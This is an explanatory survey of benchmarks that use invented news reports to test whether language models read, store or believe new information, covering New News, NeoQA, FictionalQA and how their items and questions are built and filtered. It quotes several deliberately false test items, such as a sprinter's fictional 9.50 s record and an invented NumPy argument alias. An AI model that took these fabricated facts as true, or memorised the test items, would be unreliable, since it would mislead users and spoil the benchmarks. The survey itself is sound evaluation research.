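# Benchmarks of invented news for testing whether language models use or believe new information

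## What an invented-news benchmark is and what it is meant to show

An invented-news benchmark tests how a language model handles new information. Researchers write a report of an event that never happened, give it to the model in its prompt or through further training, and then ask multiple-choice questions whose right answers depend on the report. Because the event is fictional, the model cannot have learned about it from its earlier training data, so a right answer should come from the report.

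For example, *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) contains 75 short reports. One announces that a sprinter named Andres Patel has just run 100 m in 9.50 s and is now the fastest man in the world over that distance. (The real record is Usain Bolt's 9.58 s, from 2009.) One of the five questions about this report is "Who is recognized as the fastest men's 100 m runner in the world?" The model has to choose from Michael Johnson, Usain Bolt, Carl Lewis and Andres Patel.

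The report is the *news item*. The option that the researchers count as correct, here Patel, is the *key*, and the other three are *distractors*. Johnson is known for the 200 and 400 m, and Lewis lost the 100 m record decades ago, but Bolt is the right answer for anyone who has not seen the report. A distractor that would be right if the news were false is a *prior-answer distractor*. It draws on the model's *prior knowledge*, which is whatever the model learned before the test, including facts, common sense and how machine-written text tends to read. Park and colleagues deliberately include an option in most of their questions that a model will probably choose if it has not seen the news.

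A model that picks at random among four options would be right 25% of the time. This is the *chance level*, which is 1/*k* for *k* options. It is a weaker baseline than it looks, because models do not pick at random. On the Patel question, a well-informed model that has not seen the report should choose Bolt every time and score 0%, because the scoring marks Bolt wrong even though it is the true answer. On a question with silly distractors, the same model might score far above 25% without having seen any news.

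For this reason a score means little until it is compared with scores on the same question under other conditions. In the *no-news condition* the model gets the question alone. In the *in-context condition* the prompt also contains the news item. If a model answers Bolt without the news item and Patel with it, the news item changed the answer. In the *fine-tuned condition* researchers train the model on the news item, or on texts about it, and then ask the question without the news item in the prompt. Park and colleagues ran all three conditions on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked each question five times and shuffled the order of the options, since models can favour an option for its position.

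### Why researchers invent the news

Real news does not stay new, although it would be cheaper and more natural to use than invented news. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, built a test from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, The Week and USA Today, about 30 questions a week, and scored models on each batch while it was still new. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NEOQA*, later used these quizzes to test how useful such questions remain over time. They took 1,548 four-option questions from June 2022 to January 2024, collected another 660 from the same outlets up to September 2024, and gave all 2,208 to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, without any supporting article, so it could answer only from prior knowledge. OpenAI gave the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, meaning that its training data should contain nothing newer.

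GPT-4 Turbo did better on the older questions. On those, a test that supplied the articles would often have measured the model's memory rather than its reading. But its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, nine months before the stated cutoff. Glockner and colleagues suspect that stated cutoffs are conservative and that a model's effective cutoff differs between kinds of sources. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may instead extend a few months past the stated date, which makes the model's release date the safer limit. Real events from just after a stated cutoff may therefore not be new to the model.

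The experiment does not isolate the cause of the decline, because the quizzes changed every week and the later ones may have been harder, as Glockner and colleagues concede. They rely more on the steadiness of the decline, which seems reasonable but leaves the exact month of the drop uncertain.

Accuracy on the unseen news stayed above the 25% expected from random guessing. Glockner and colleagues attribute this to common sense, which lets a model rule out some distractors. Older knowledge may also explain part of it, because about 12% of the RealTime QA questions need no recent information. For example, after Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, one question was what year the browser first appeared. A model that answered all of that 12% correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25, or 34%. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that Kasai and colleagues tested without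 articles, scored 44.9%, so older knowledge probably does not explain all of it.

More careful distractors have not stopped models from beating chance without access to the news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested chatbots on five-option questions about same-day BBC reports, with distractors meant to prevent answering by elimination. The models in their comparison scored 89–97% with web search on and 51–61% with it off, where chance is 20%.

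Inventing the news helps prevent a model from answering from its training data or by making an educated guess. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) has one test about an invented world and another about real news, both with short-answer questions rather than multiple choice. The invented world is filled with fictional creatures so that nothing a model learned in earlier training could supply the answers. With real news, a model can guess from what it already knows about the background to an event. For example, when asked who refereed a cricket match between India and Pakistan in September 2025, a Gemini model without the article named Javagal Srinath, another match referee. That was wrong, but such guesses are sometimes right. An invented sprint record gives less protection against them than an invented creature does, because a model already knows a good deal about sprinting.

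Researchers can also create information that is new to a model by falsifying a settled fact, as several older test sets do. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, describe how such edits conflict with the model's other knowledge. One edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. The question of which countries are likely to win the 2028 European football championship then has no clear answer, because everything else the model knows still puts British teams in Europe. When Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on edits to entrenched facts like this one, it answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. A low score there may reflect the contradiction more than an inability to learn. Zheng and colleagues instead invent events for the years 2030 to 2035, which disturb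 little of what a model already knows.

The Patel item lies in between. It displaces a known fact, but sprint records do get broken, and a new record holder changes nothing else in athletics. Park and colleagues aimed throughout for plausible news that contradicts nothing fixed about the world. Not all of their items are invented, however. One reports that Donald Trump launched a cryptocurrency called $TRUMP, which he did in January 2025. The Qwen2.5 models came out in 2024, so their training data could not have included the launch. A model with later training data may well answer from that data, so for this item New News has the same problem as the news quizzes.

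### What a right answer might mean

Suppose a model picks Patel. Someone might conclude that the model can read the report, that it has stored the report, or that it believes the report. These claims lead to different predictions about the same item.

The in-context condition tests reading. If the model can read the report, it should answer Patel when the report is in the prompt and Bolt when it is not. If the report is edited to credit a different runner, the model should name that runner instead. This doesn't show what the model will say in its next conversation, when the report is gone. It also doesn't show that the model takes the report as true, since a person can answer questions about a novel without thinking its events took place. Reading is still a real ability, and some models lack it. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, struggled to find the right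 answers even with the news in the prompt.

Storing is tested in the fine-tuned condition, where the model should answer Patel with no report in the prompt. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization, where a model reproduces its training text word for word, from factual memorization, where it has the content and can apply it in new settings. A model with only verbatim memorization might finish the sentence that begins "Andres Patel just ran" and still choose Bolt when the question is worded differently. A model with factual memorization should also work out the consequences of the news, for example that a run of 9.55 s would beat Bolt's time but would not set a new world record, because Patel's time is faster.

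A model that can use news in its prompt may still fail to learn that news through training. Park and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more answered well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. The main aim of their paper was to close this gap.

Reading and storing are both about *use*, meaning that the model answers in line with the news when asked, whether or not it takes the news to be true. *Belief* is a stronger claim. A model that believes the report treats it as a fact about the world across tasks, under challenge and without attributing it to the prompt. If asked to estimate the highest average speed a human has reached over 100 m, it would divide 100 by 9.50 and answer 10.5 metres per second, even if the question didn't mention Patel. If told that Bolt holds the record, it would disagree. It also wouldn't begin its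 answer with "according to the report". Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that ordinary models that go along with a false fact in their prompt usually name the prompt as the source.

The multiple-choice answer does not show whether a model believes the report. When the report is in the prompt, a model will choose Patel whether it believes the report or has only read it. After fine-tuning, a model might choose Patel because it has stored a sentence that it would abandon at the first objection.

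### What the three main benchmarks were for

New News, NeoQA and FictionalQA appeared within about two months of each other. They are superficially similar but have different purposes.

| | New News | NeoQA | FictionalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| News | 75 short reports | 1,800 articles on 150 events | 1,500 documents on 100 events |
| Questions | 375 | 1,517 answerable, 5,831 unanswerable | 3,036, from 7,500 drafts |
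| Options | 4 | 7 | 4 (also a version with 10) |
| Author | Humans, almost entirely | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Purpose | Compare learning from the prompt with learning through training | Test whether answers rely on the evidence supplied | Study how models memorize text and facts |

In a smaller benchmark, each report has a larger effect on the score. New News has five subject areas with 15 reports each, and five questions per report. A model that gets every question about one report wrong loses 6.7 percentage points in that area. Generating reports by machine makes larger benchmarks possible but introduces other faults.

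Glockner and colleagues built NeoQA to test systems that search for documents and answer from what they find. Such a system should answer when the documents contain enough information and decline otherwise. One of the seven options therefore always states that the question is unanswerable, and it becomes the correct choice when the researchers remove an article that the answer requires. If a Patel question followed this design, neither "Patel" nor "Bolt" would earn credit once the report was gone, and the correct response would be to decline. The score does not depend on whether the model thinks the articles are true, so a model that took them all for fiction could get full marks.

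Researchers use FictionalQA in training experiments. They mix its documents into ordinary web text, train a model on the mixture, and track when the model can repeat the documents and when it can answer questions about them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that it is not "a benchmark in the traditional sense", mainly because knowledge of fictional events is of no practical use. They wanted facts that would not interact with anything the model already knew, and Glockner and colleagues also filled NeoQA with fictional names. Invented content suits the purposes of both datasets, but it also means that a typical question in either has no counterpart to Usain Bolt. The model has no earlier answer to give up, so a right answer cannot show that it revised one.

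*New News* is the only one of the three papers that presents its subject as a matter of belief. Park and colleagues begin with the ability to adapt one's beliefs to new information, giving the example of people who revised their expectations about the economy and politics after learning that Trump had won the 2024 election. But they measure accuracy on four-option questions, which is evidence about whether models use new information.

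## Inventing the news items

An invented news item has to be new to the model and specific enough that a question about it has a single right answer. It should also be believable, because a model that takes a report for fiction may treat it differently. Newness and believability conflict, since the easiest way to make an event new is to make it strange. New News, NeoQA and FictionalQA each make a different compromise.

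### Writing each item by hand

Park and colleagues wrote almost all of New News themselves. Its five subjects are mathematics, coding, discoveries, leaderboards and events. Each item had to be plausible and have consequences that a model could work out. The Patel report meets both requirements, since an improvement of 0.08 seconds is believable and still changes the answers to several questions. Items with larger consequences are harder to make plausible. In one of the discoveries, an astrophysicist named Ming Zhou finds the first artificial signal from an extraterrestrial civilization, and the signal is in Morse code. A careful reader might wonder why aliens would use a code that humans invented in the 19th century.

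The items also differ in whether they contradict what a model has already learned. One mathematics item defines a new operation, "addiplication", as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Nothing the model has learned contradicts this, and a definition cannot be false. In one coding item, version 2.7.0 of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, accepts "dim" as another name for the argument "axis". The model has to replace what it learned, because the same code produces an error in the versions it learned about. An average over all five subjects therefore mixes learning an extra fact with replacing an old one, and a model could be good at the first and bad at the second.

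New News is small because its items are written by hand, which is slow. Park and colleagues tried to generate more with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. The generated news was often plausible and consequential, but too vague to write questions about. For example, if a report says that a city will "transform" its public transport, a reader can't infer how any particular fare or route will change. Park and colleagues report this problem informally, without counts, and newer models may well do better.

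### Building a timeline of events

Glockner and colleagues deal with vagueness by having the model settle the facts before it writes any articles. For NeoQA, GPT-4o first listed 20 news genres, 20 types of event in each genre and 10 one-sentence summaries for each type, which made 4,000 summaries, all without names. Glockner and colleagues drew 15 summaries at random, including one about a pop-up restaurant that sells fusion desserts, and used each as the start of a timeline of ten events.

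GPT-4o then goes through the same steps for every event:

1. It writes a ten-sentence outline and adds up to two further details to each sentence, so that the outline has at least 20 separate facts. In another pass it corrects whatever contradicts earlier events.
2. It picks out each new person, place, organization or product. A program searches Wikipedia for the name, and if there is a match, GPT-4o proposes other names until one has none.
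3. It writes a record for each new name and updates the records of names that return. The dessert timeline features a food blogger called Selvia Renek. Her record gives her date of birth, her hair colour, her Varentian nationality and her degree from the University of Alveris, and it gains a dated line with every event she takes part in.
4. It suggests several directions for the next event, and a random draw selects one. It then writes three versions of that event, of which only one can happen, and a second random draw decides which one does. The process returns to step 1.

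At each step, GPT-4o receives the earlier outlines and the records, which help it keep track of who is who. By the end of the dessert timeline, Renek has gone from praising a dish to investigating a supply chain, and a local committee is running an ethical certification scheme.

In the last step, Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o write the articles under four editorial profiles (progressive, conservative, objective and sensational) to imitate how news outlets emphasize different parts of a story. For each profile, the model chose three sets of facts from the outline and wrote an article from each set, for 12 articles per event. The articles average about 356 tokens, or roughly 270 words.

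Since no article contains the whole outline, researchers can withhold a fact by leaving out the articles that mention it. This works only if each article contains all its chosen facts and none of the others. GPT-4o therefore revised each draft twice, first deleting claims that the chosen facts did not support and then adding any missing facts. Glockner and colleagues checked the articles with a separate model trained to detect whether one text implies another. It found 98.1% of the chosen facts in the articles. It classified 92.2% of the facts that should have been absent as absent and 0.5% as present, and gave no usable result for the rest.

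These checks compare an article with its outline, so they do not show whether the outlines agree with each other. Glockner and colleagues concede that a timeline may contain many inconsistencies, some of them intractable, and their experiments do not account for these. Suppose a public forum is dated 10 July in one event and 12 July in a later one. A question about the time between the announcement and the forum would then have two defensible answers. Human annotators agreed with the dataset's answers in 94% of the 350 cases they checked, but they would seldom have caught such an error because they saw only the two articles or sentences that a question relied on.

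Glockner and colleagues also did not ask people how natural the articles sound, because they argue that the fictional names make an objective comparison with real news impossible. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers could replace the names in the real articles too.

### Why new names are not enough

Suppose a model writes a story about the fictional Merrow Bank, which loses money on bonds and collapses within days as its customers rush to withdraw their deposits. A reader who is asked what the regulators do about the deposits, and who remembers the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, will guess that they guarantee all of them. Because the plot follows a real event, a right answer does not show that the reader has seen the story.

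A language model asked for realistic news may well produce real stories with the names changed, because its idea of realistic news comes from real events. Some researchers ask for such stories deliberately. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, gave GPT-4 short passages based on Wikipedia and told it to use them as templates, replacing the people, countries and laws with invented ones. They kept 120 of the texts and inserted them into the training data of a partly trained model. *SynthWorlds* (2025) takes connected facts from a real knowledge base, changes the names and dates, and generates documents from the result. The renaming is meant to create two matching worlds, so that the difference between a model's scores on the real and renamed versions indicates how much its knowledge of the real names helped.

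Familiar plots also distort the results less in the experiment by Chang and colleagues than they would in a quiz. The researchers measured the probability a model assigned to the last words of a sentence just before it trained on the passage, and how much this probability rose afterwards. The first measurement accounts for any ending that the template made easy to guess, which a benchmark that reports only the share of right answers does not do.

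The random draws in step 4 of NeoQA's procedure are meant to solve this problem. After accusations against a company called Amber Glaze Delights, GPT-4o suggested that the company would suspend operations for an internal audit. A real company might do this, so a model could easily guess it. The draw selected a different continuation, and all later events had to build on it.

A timeline of ten events has nine such junctions. If one of the three versions matched a real story at every junction, the chance of following that story to the end would be 1 in 3⁹, or about 1 in 20,000. The draws therefore protect well against copying a long chain of real events, but less well against copying single events. The first event has no junction before it, and any event may still resemble a real one, as Glockner and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure how often this happens. All the versions come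 from GPT-4o, so a similar model may find the story easy to guess even if the story copies no real events.

### Many documents about one event

A New News item is usually one sentence. FictionalQA describes each event in 15 documents, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted to study how variety in the texts affects what a model learns.

GPT-4o wrote 100 seed events, each a short paragraph. It then expanded each seed into a "fictsheet", a structured list of the people and organizations involved and of what happened, where, when and why. From each fictsheet it wrote five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. Researchers can train a model on four of these styles and test it on the fifth.

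The variety may help a model learn the facts. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on the fictsheets alone, the models memorized most of the text but improved least on the questions. However, training used only about 66 fictsheets, compared with around 1,000 documents when the full texts were divided by event in the same way. The number of texts could therefore explain the result as well as their style could.

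Getting variety between events is harder. A model given the same request 100 times tends to repeat the same few ideas. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore put a different year and some random words into the request for each seed. They also set the model to vary its output more when writing seeds and documents than when writing fictsheets.

The researchers also had to keep the model from writing science fiction. The passages that Chang and colleagues generated with GPT-4 show how easily this can happen. Their prompt asked for fake knowledge plausible enough for someone to believe, but one passage describes, in the style of an encyclopedia entry, the fortieth government of Mars, which took office on "5 Outcrop 6678" and opened embassies on two of Jupiter's moons. The prompt also told GPT-4 to begin and end every sentence with a name and to avoid pronouns. This made it easy to test whether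 a model could supply the final name, but it also made the prose stilted.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues told GPT-4o to invent events on Earth that might have happened but never did, and to avoid time travel, space travel, quantum entanglement and phrases such as "In a world". This eliminated stories about Martians, but some of the events are still odd, including one about a sound-absorbing moat at Lake Ypsilon and another about ice cream carts run by AI. These events would work poorly in a test of belief, because a model has good reason to doubt them.

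The random words did not make the documents varied enough either. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found many duplicate questions and suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they wanted. Repeated names are probably not the main cause, although some names are similar, such as Lila Sorvino, Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott. When the researchers compared groups of documents about training events with groups about held-out events, fewer than 7% of all the names in any two groups appeared in both, compared with 18% to 39% of all words. If the stories resemble each other, they do so mostly in their style and the kinds of things that happen in them, and these similarities are harder to detect and remove than repeated names.

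### Changing facts about real people and companies

Some New News items, such as the Patel report, change a known real-world fact. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) describes a way to generate many such reports.

Li and Goyal began with 1,000 people, companies, landmarks and other subjects. To make sure the models they were testing knew each subject, they had the models write an encyclopedia article about it and compared this with the real Wikipedia page. GPT-4o then listed current facts about the subject and dropped those that could not change, such as who invented something, or were very unlikely to, such as the location of the White House. For each remaining fact, it invented an update and a sequence of events leading to it. Li and Goyal found that the updates were more realistic when GPT-4o also had to work out how they came about.

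Next they asked the tested models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whether each old and new statement was true. They kept a pair only if the models accepted the old statement and rejected the new one, which removed about 30% of the pairs. Finally, GPT-4o wrote five news articles about each update. For example, the actress Zendaya works with luxury fashion brands, but in the invented news they cut ties with her after an advertisement causes a scandal.

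The usual way to change a fact is to swap one name or number for another, but Li and Goyal classed about 90% of their updates as rewrites that no such swap could produce. In a sample of 50 updates, 40% had a cause outside the subject itself, and the articles described wider effects for 42%. In samples of 50 from two earlier datasets, GrowOVER and ConflictBank, neither figure was above 6%.

Swapping can also produce nonsense. One ConflictBank item has Elizabeth II married to a man named Harry Garnett from 2034 to 2044, although she died in 2022. Li and Goyal judged more than 40% of the dated facts in that dataset logically impossible. Such items may be acceptable in ConflictBank, which tests how models cope with misinformation. They would be unfair in a test of learning from news, because a model would be right to reject the marriage.

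Using real subjects also has drawbacks. Different updates about one subject often contradicted each other, so Li and Goyal kept only one per subject. Real events can also come to resemble an invented one. In one of their updates, Intuit, an American software company, closes its budgeting app Mint and moves the functions into its QuickBooks software. Intuit did close Mint in March 2024, although it directed users to a different product. Publishing realistic articles about an invented scandal involving a living person also raises an ethical problem.

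For each subject, Li and Goyal mixed five invented articles with about 48 recent real ones, to imitate the mix of news a model would receive in practice. This is realistic, but some of the real articles may repeat the old fact or describe a world in which it still holds. If a model keeps the old answer after this training, it may have failed to learn the update, or the real articles may have outweighed it.

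### Fixing the facts more tightly

Methods published in 2026 give researchers more control over what stays the same between documents. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests whether false documents can mislead AI systems that search for sources and write reports. For each topic, a shared blueprint contains one false conclusion and the false figures that support it. A model then writes documents in different styles, such as a research paper or a forum post, and must keep the conclusion and figures unchanged. In FictionalQA, by contrast, a change of style can also change which facts a document mentions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* also lets researchers vary the apparent publisher separately from the claim. A benchmark of invented news could use this to test whether a model accepts the same report more readily from a newspaper than from an anonymous post.

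The model in that pipeline also has instructions not to mention that the documents are synthetic. This is sensible, since an article that calls itself fictional is useless as news. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) generates articles to test fake-news detectors. Its pipeline revises each article, for example by adding references to authorities or further context, and then uses fixed rules to remove any disclaimers. Such rules remove only explicit labels, so a model may still recognize an invented article by its content.

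Liu and colleagues went further in ContinuousBench by inventing creatures, which they call Geminon. A program generates a record of each creature's type, abilities, size and the forms it evolves into. The articles draw on these records, so researchers know which articles contain the answer to a question. They can also set how often a fact appears. In one set of questions each fact occurs in about 200 articles, and in another it occurs in only one. Liu and colleagues plan to generate a new set of creatures every quarter, so that a model cannot have learned the answers from an earlier release.

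An invented name can still hint at the answer, as with Boreling, a creature whose name suggests cold and whose type is ice. Liu and colleagues therefore also require that a model score near chance before it trains on the articles. The larger drawback for a news benchmark is that a list of attributes describes no event. Questions can test whether a model knows Boreling's type, but not whether it can work out causes and consequences, as it could for a new sprint record or a company scandal.

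## Writing questions that need the news

A question in an invented-news benchmark has to make sense on its own, because the model sees it without the news report in the no-news and fine-tuned conditions. The news must determine exactly one right answer, and there should be no reliable way to find that answer without knowing the news.

These requirements conflict, because a question that stands alone has to name its subject, and the name may reveal what happened. One New News item reports that the European Union has dissolved, and one question about it is "Was the dissolution of the European Union widely anticipated?" Before any training on the report, Qwen2.5 7B reasoned that experts had not generally expected a complete dissolution, and chose the option that it "took many by surprise". That answer fits the news, but the model could choose it without the news because the question already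 implies that the dissolution took place.

Even hand-written questions can have a second right answer. Another New News item defines PrimeC(*n*) as the number of different prime factors of *n* plus the smallest of them. The model has to choose a true statement about PrimeC for positive integers, and the options include "always greater than or equal to 2" and "can be zero". The first option holds from *n* = 2 upwards, where the value is at least 3. But 1 has no prime factors, and the definition does not cover that case. If the missing smallest factor counts as 0, PrimeC(1) is 0, which supports "can be zero".

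### From restatement to consequence

Questions also differ in how directly the report states the answer. The Patel question is a *restatement* because it repeats the report's description of Patel almost word for word, leaving out the name. A right answer shows that the model can supply the name, but the model may do so by matching words.

Words shared by the report and the question can also mislead a model. Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B a report that Japan Airlines was operating the first commercial supersonic passenger jet since the Concorde, then asked which airlines operated the first commercial supersonic passenger jet. The correct answer was British Airways and Air France, which flew the Concorde, but the model chose Japan Airlines, apparently because it matched the word "first" and ignored "since".

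In an *application* question, the model has to apply a definition to a new case, such as the addiplication of 3 and 4. The answer, (3 + 4) · 4 = 28, appears nowhere in the report, so repeating the definition is not enough. However, the name "addiplication" suggests a mixture of addition and multiplication, which makes two of the distractors, 7 (the sum) and 12 (the product), less likely. A model that guesses from the name has only 24 and 28 left.

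A wrong answer to such a question can reveal partial learning. Another item defines the "sumgit transform" of a function *f* as *g*(*n*) = log(*f*(1) + … + *f*(*n*)). If *f* always equals 1, the sum is *n* and the right answer is log(*n*). A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, trained on paraphrases of the definition, answered *n* instead. It may have learned the sum but not the logarithm, or guessed the sum from the name.

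A *consequence* question requires the model to combine the news with something it already knew. In the invented version of NumPy, "dim" is another name for the argument "axis", and the model has to predict the output of code that sums the table [[1, 2], [3, 4]] with dim=0. Setting this argument to 0 adds up each column, so the answer is [4, 6]. Each distractor corresponds to a different mistake:

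- A model that has not learned about the change should expect an error message.
- A model that sums the rows instead of the columns should choose [3, 7].
- A model that ignores the argument and sums the whole table should choose 10.

A right answer is good evidence that the model has connected the news with its knowledge of NumPy. But PyTorch, another popular Python library, already calls this argument "dim", so a model that confuses the two libraries could choose [4, 6] without the news.

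Some questions are about less direct consequences of the news. One report makes Puerto Rico the 51st US state, and one of the questions is which states have two-word names that do not contain "New", "North", "South" or "West". The right answer changes from Rhode Island alone to Rhode Island and Puerto Rico. After plain fine-tuning on the report, Qwen2.5 7B chose a list that included West Virginia and New Hampshire, which the question rules out. Its answer doesn't show whether it had learned about Puerto Rico, because it failed to filter the names correctly.

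A right answer to a more distant question is usually better evidence that a model can use the news, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret. Asking both near and distant questions about the same report, as New News does, helps explain wrong answers. If a model names Patel but cannot say whether 9.55 s would be a world record, it has the fact but fails to use it. If it gets both wrong, it may not have the fact at all.

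### Combining two facts

NeoQA's answerable questions require at least two facts, usually from different articles. For each event and each pair of events in a timeline, GPT-4o selected sentences from the outlines and wrote questions that should require all of those sentences.

In a *multi-hop* question, the two sentences share a person, place or organization, called the *bridge entity*. GPT-4o writes a question that describes the bridge entity using one sentence, and the answer is a detail from the other. One question in the dessert timeline is what the writer of an investigative piece linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal doubted about an ethical certification program. To answer, a model must work out from one article that the writer is Selvia Renek, then find in another that she doubted whether the program was robust enough to address systemic issues.

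Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed rules for writing these questions. It was not allowed to name the bridge entity, and it could mention a detail such as a person's profession only if the selected sentences contained it. Each question also has a date, because later events might change the answer.

A right answer still doesn't show that the model took both steps. Glockner and colleagues removed the articles that identified the bridge entity and left those that contained the answer, so the correct response was to decline. Seven open models often answered anyway, and 70% to 91% of their errors, depending on the model, were the original answer rather than a distractor. In the dessert example, a model that reads about Renek's doubts may simply assume that she is the author in question. Only comparing the model's answers with and without the bridge article can show whether it used that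 article.

To answer a *time-span* question, the model has to find two dates and work out the time between them, such as the number of days from the announcement of a public forum to the forum itself. A right answer suggests that the model found both dates, though two wrong dates can also give the right answer. When the seven open models, all from 2024, had all the evidence, they scored 21% to 67% on these questions and 68% to 83% on multi-hop questions. The larger models generally did better on time spans. GPT-4 Turbo, tested on a smaller sample, scored 84% on time spans and 88% on multi-hop questions, so the difference between the two types may matter little for stronger models.

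### Why generated questions failed in New News

Park and colleagues tried to generate both news and questions with o1 and o3, but gave up on both. The models' questions usually either did not stand alone, even though the prompt required it, or contained hidden cues to the answer. The answer options were also often unusable, because a test-taker could work out the correct one just by knowing that exactly one was correct. For example, if two options mean the same thing, neither can be correct.

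Park and colleagues give no examples or counts of these failures, but they published some training questions, written by Qwen2.5 7B, that have similar faults. One is how "this newly authenticated letter" might affect our understanding of Leonardo and Michelangelo. A reader who has not seen the report can't tell which letter this is. Another is how much the Feathered Goliath weighs, but the report about this invented bird gives only its height. Such faults matter less in training material than in a test, where the model would lose a point on a question nobody could answer.

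### How NeoQA filters its questions

For NeoQA, Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o write each question with access to every event up to the question's date. This helped it avoid questions that other events would answer differently, but a question could then depend on a detail outside the sentences selected as evidence. The researchers therefore gave each question back to GPT-4o with only those sentences, and dropped the question if GPT-4o did not choose the correct answer.

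| | Multi-hop | Time-span | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | 1,201 | 1,438 | 2,639 |
| Dropped because GPT-4o could not answer from the intended evidence | 362 | 564 | 926 |
| Dropped because the wording leaked the evidence | not tested | 196 | 196 |
| Kept | 839 | 678 | 1,517 |

In 91% of the 926 failures, GPT-4o judged the evidence insufficient. In the other 9%, or about 83 questions, it chose a distractor.

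The leaks came instead from an attempt to handle vague dates. The outlines sometimes give dates such as "early June", so a question about a time span has no single right answer. Glockner and colleagues told GPT-4o to state its assumptions in such cases, for example that early June means 1 June. This made the answers definite, but some of the assumptions contained the evidence that the model being tested was supposed to find.

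In one leaked question, the reader has to assume that a six-month data collection at some community centres begins on 1 March 2027, and that a transport company plans to start its second round of field tests on 1 October 2027. The reader then has to work out how much time passes between the end of the data collection and the start of the tests. Six months from 1 March is 1 September, so the reader can get the answer, one month, without an article. Other assumptions don't give away the answer. For example, a reader who has to assume that a monitoring period begins on the day it is announced still has to find that day in the news.

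Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the remaining time-span questions with some or all of the evidence missing. They dropped the 27 questions it answered correctly with no evidence and another 169 it answered correctly with one of the required sentences missing.

This filter's prompt told GPT-4o to choose "Unknown" rather than guess, so it finds questions whose wording contains the answer but may miss questions whose answer is easy to guess. Finding those takes a blind test in which the model has to guess. The filter also skipped the multi-hop questions.

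### What the human check covered

After filtering, Glockner and colleagues had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers check each of 350 cases. The sample included 200 multi-hop questions that GPT-4o had altered to make them unanswerable. A *false-premise* question contradicts the evidence, for example by giving a person the wrong surname. An *uncertain-specificity* question adds a detail that the evidence neither confirms nor rules out.

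Overall agreement was 94%, but it varied by question type. A majority of workers agreed with NeoQA's labels on all 100 multi-hop questions, 98% of the 50 time-span questions, 93% of the 100 false-premise questions and 87% of the 100 uncertain-specificity questions. The last type is the hardest to judge. For example, one altered version of the Renek question concerns her doubts about whether the program could address exploitative labour practices. The evidence mentions only "systemic issues", which a reader could reasonably take to include exploitative labour.

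The workers agreed less with each other. *Fleiss's kappa* measures agreement beyond chance. It is κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the observed agreement between pairs of workers and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.52 overall, 0.71 for multi-hop questions and 0.39 for both kinds of altered question.

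A kappa of 0.52 is compatible with 94% agreement with the labels, because a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes. Suppose there are two equally common answers, and each worker independently chooses the right one 85% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 94% of the time, while two workers would agree on about 75% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0.49. The real task didn't fit these assumptions exactly, but the labels may well be more accurate than the individual judgements.

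The check was also easier than the benchmark. For answerable questions, the workers saw the key and only one of the five distractors, so they could not tell whether any of the other four was also right. They read a machine-written justification for each option too. The 94% is therefore good evidence that most keys are right, but weaker evidence that they are the only right options.

### Whether a model should do the filtering

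NeoQA's filters removed 43% of its answerable questions, including more than half of the time-span questions. Many of the removed questions were probably broken. GPT-4o had access to the other events when it wrote the questions, so when it later judged the evidence insufficient, the question most likely relied on information it no longer had. Checking 2,639 questions by hand would also have taken far more work than filtering them automatically.

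But GPT-4o may have failed some sound questions because they were hard, for example by miscalculating a date or being too cautious about an inference. The filter drops these questions as if a fact were missing. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge this and call the filter conservative. They do not report a human check of the dropped questions, so nobody knows how many were sound. Having people review even 100 of them would give a rough estimate.

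The filter also makes NeoQA less suitable for testing whether a stronger model reasons better, because Glockner and colleagues dropped every question that GPT-4o got wrong when given exactly the right sentences. Models still had plenty of room to fail in the main experiments, where they had to find the evidence among as many as 120 articles.

Other benchmarks use a model's failures differently. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark about architecture, researchers generated 2,200 questions and gave them to four models. Human reviewers then examined the 1,013 questions that at most half of the models got right, including 147 that every model got wrong. A question that every model gets wrong may be difficult, ambiguous or invalid, and the reviewers can keep the difficult ones. This takes more work, but one model's ability doesn't limit how difficult the questions can be.

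Comparing two models can also help distinguish hard questions from broken ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for training questions that keeps a question if a strong model solves it at least 12.5 percentage points more often than a weak one, or if the weak model never solves it. When the weak model does better, the reference answer is often plausible but wrong. The filter also keeps questions that neither model ever solves, although the comparison cannot show whether these are hard or broken.

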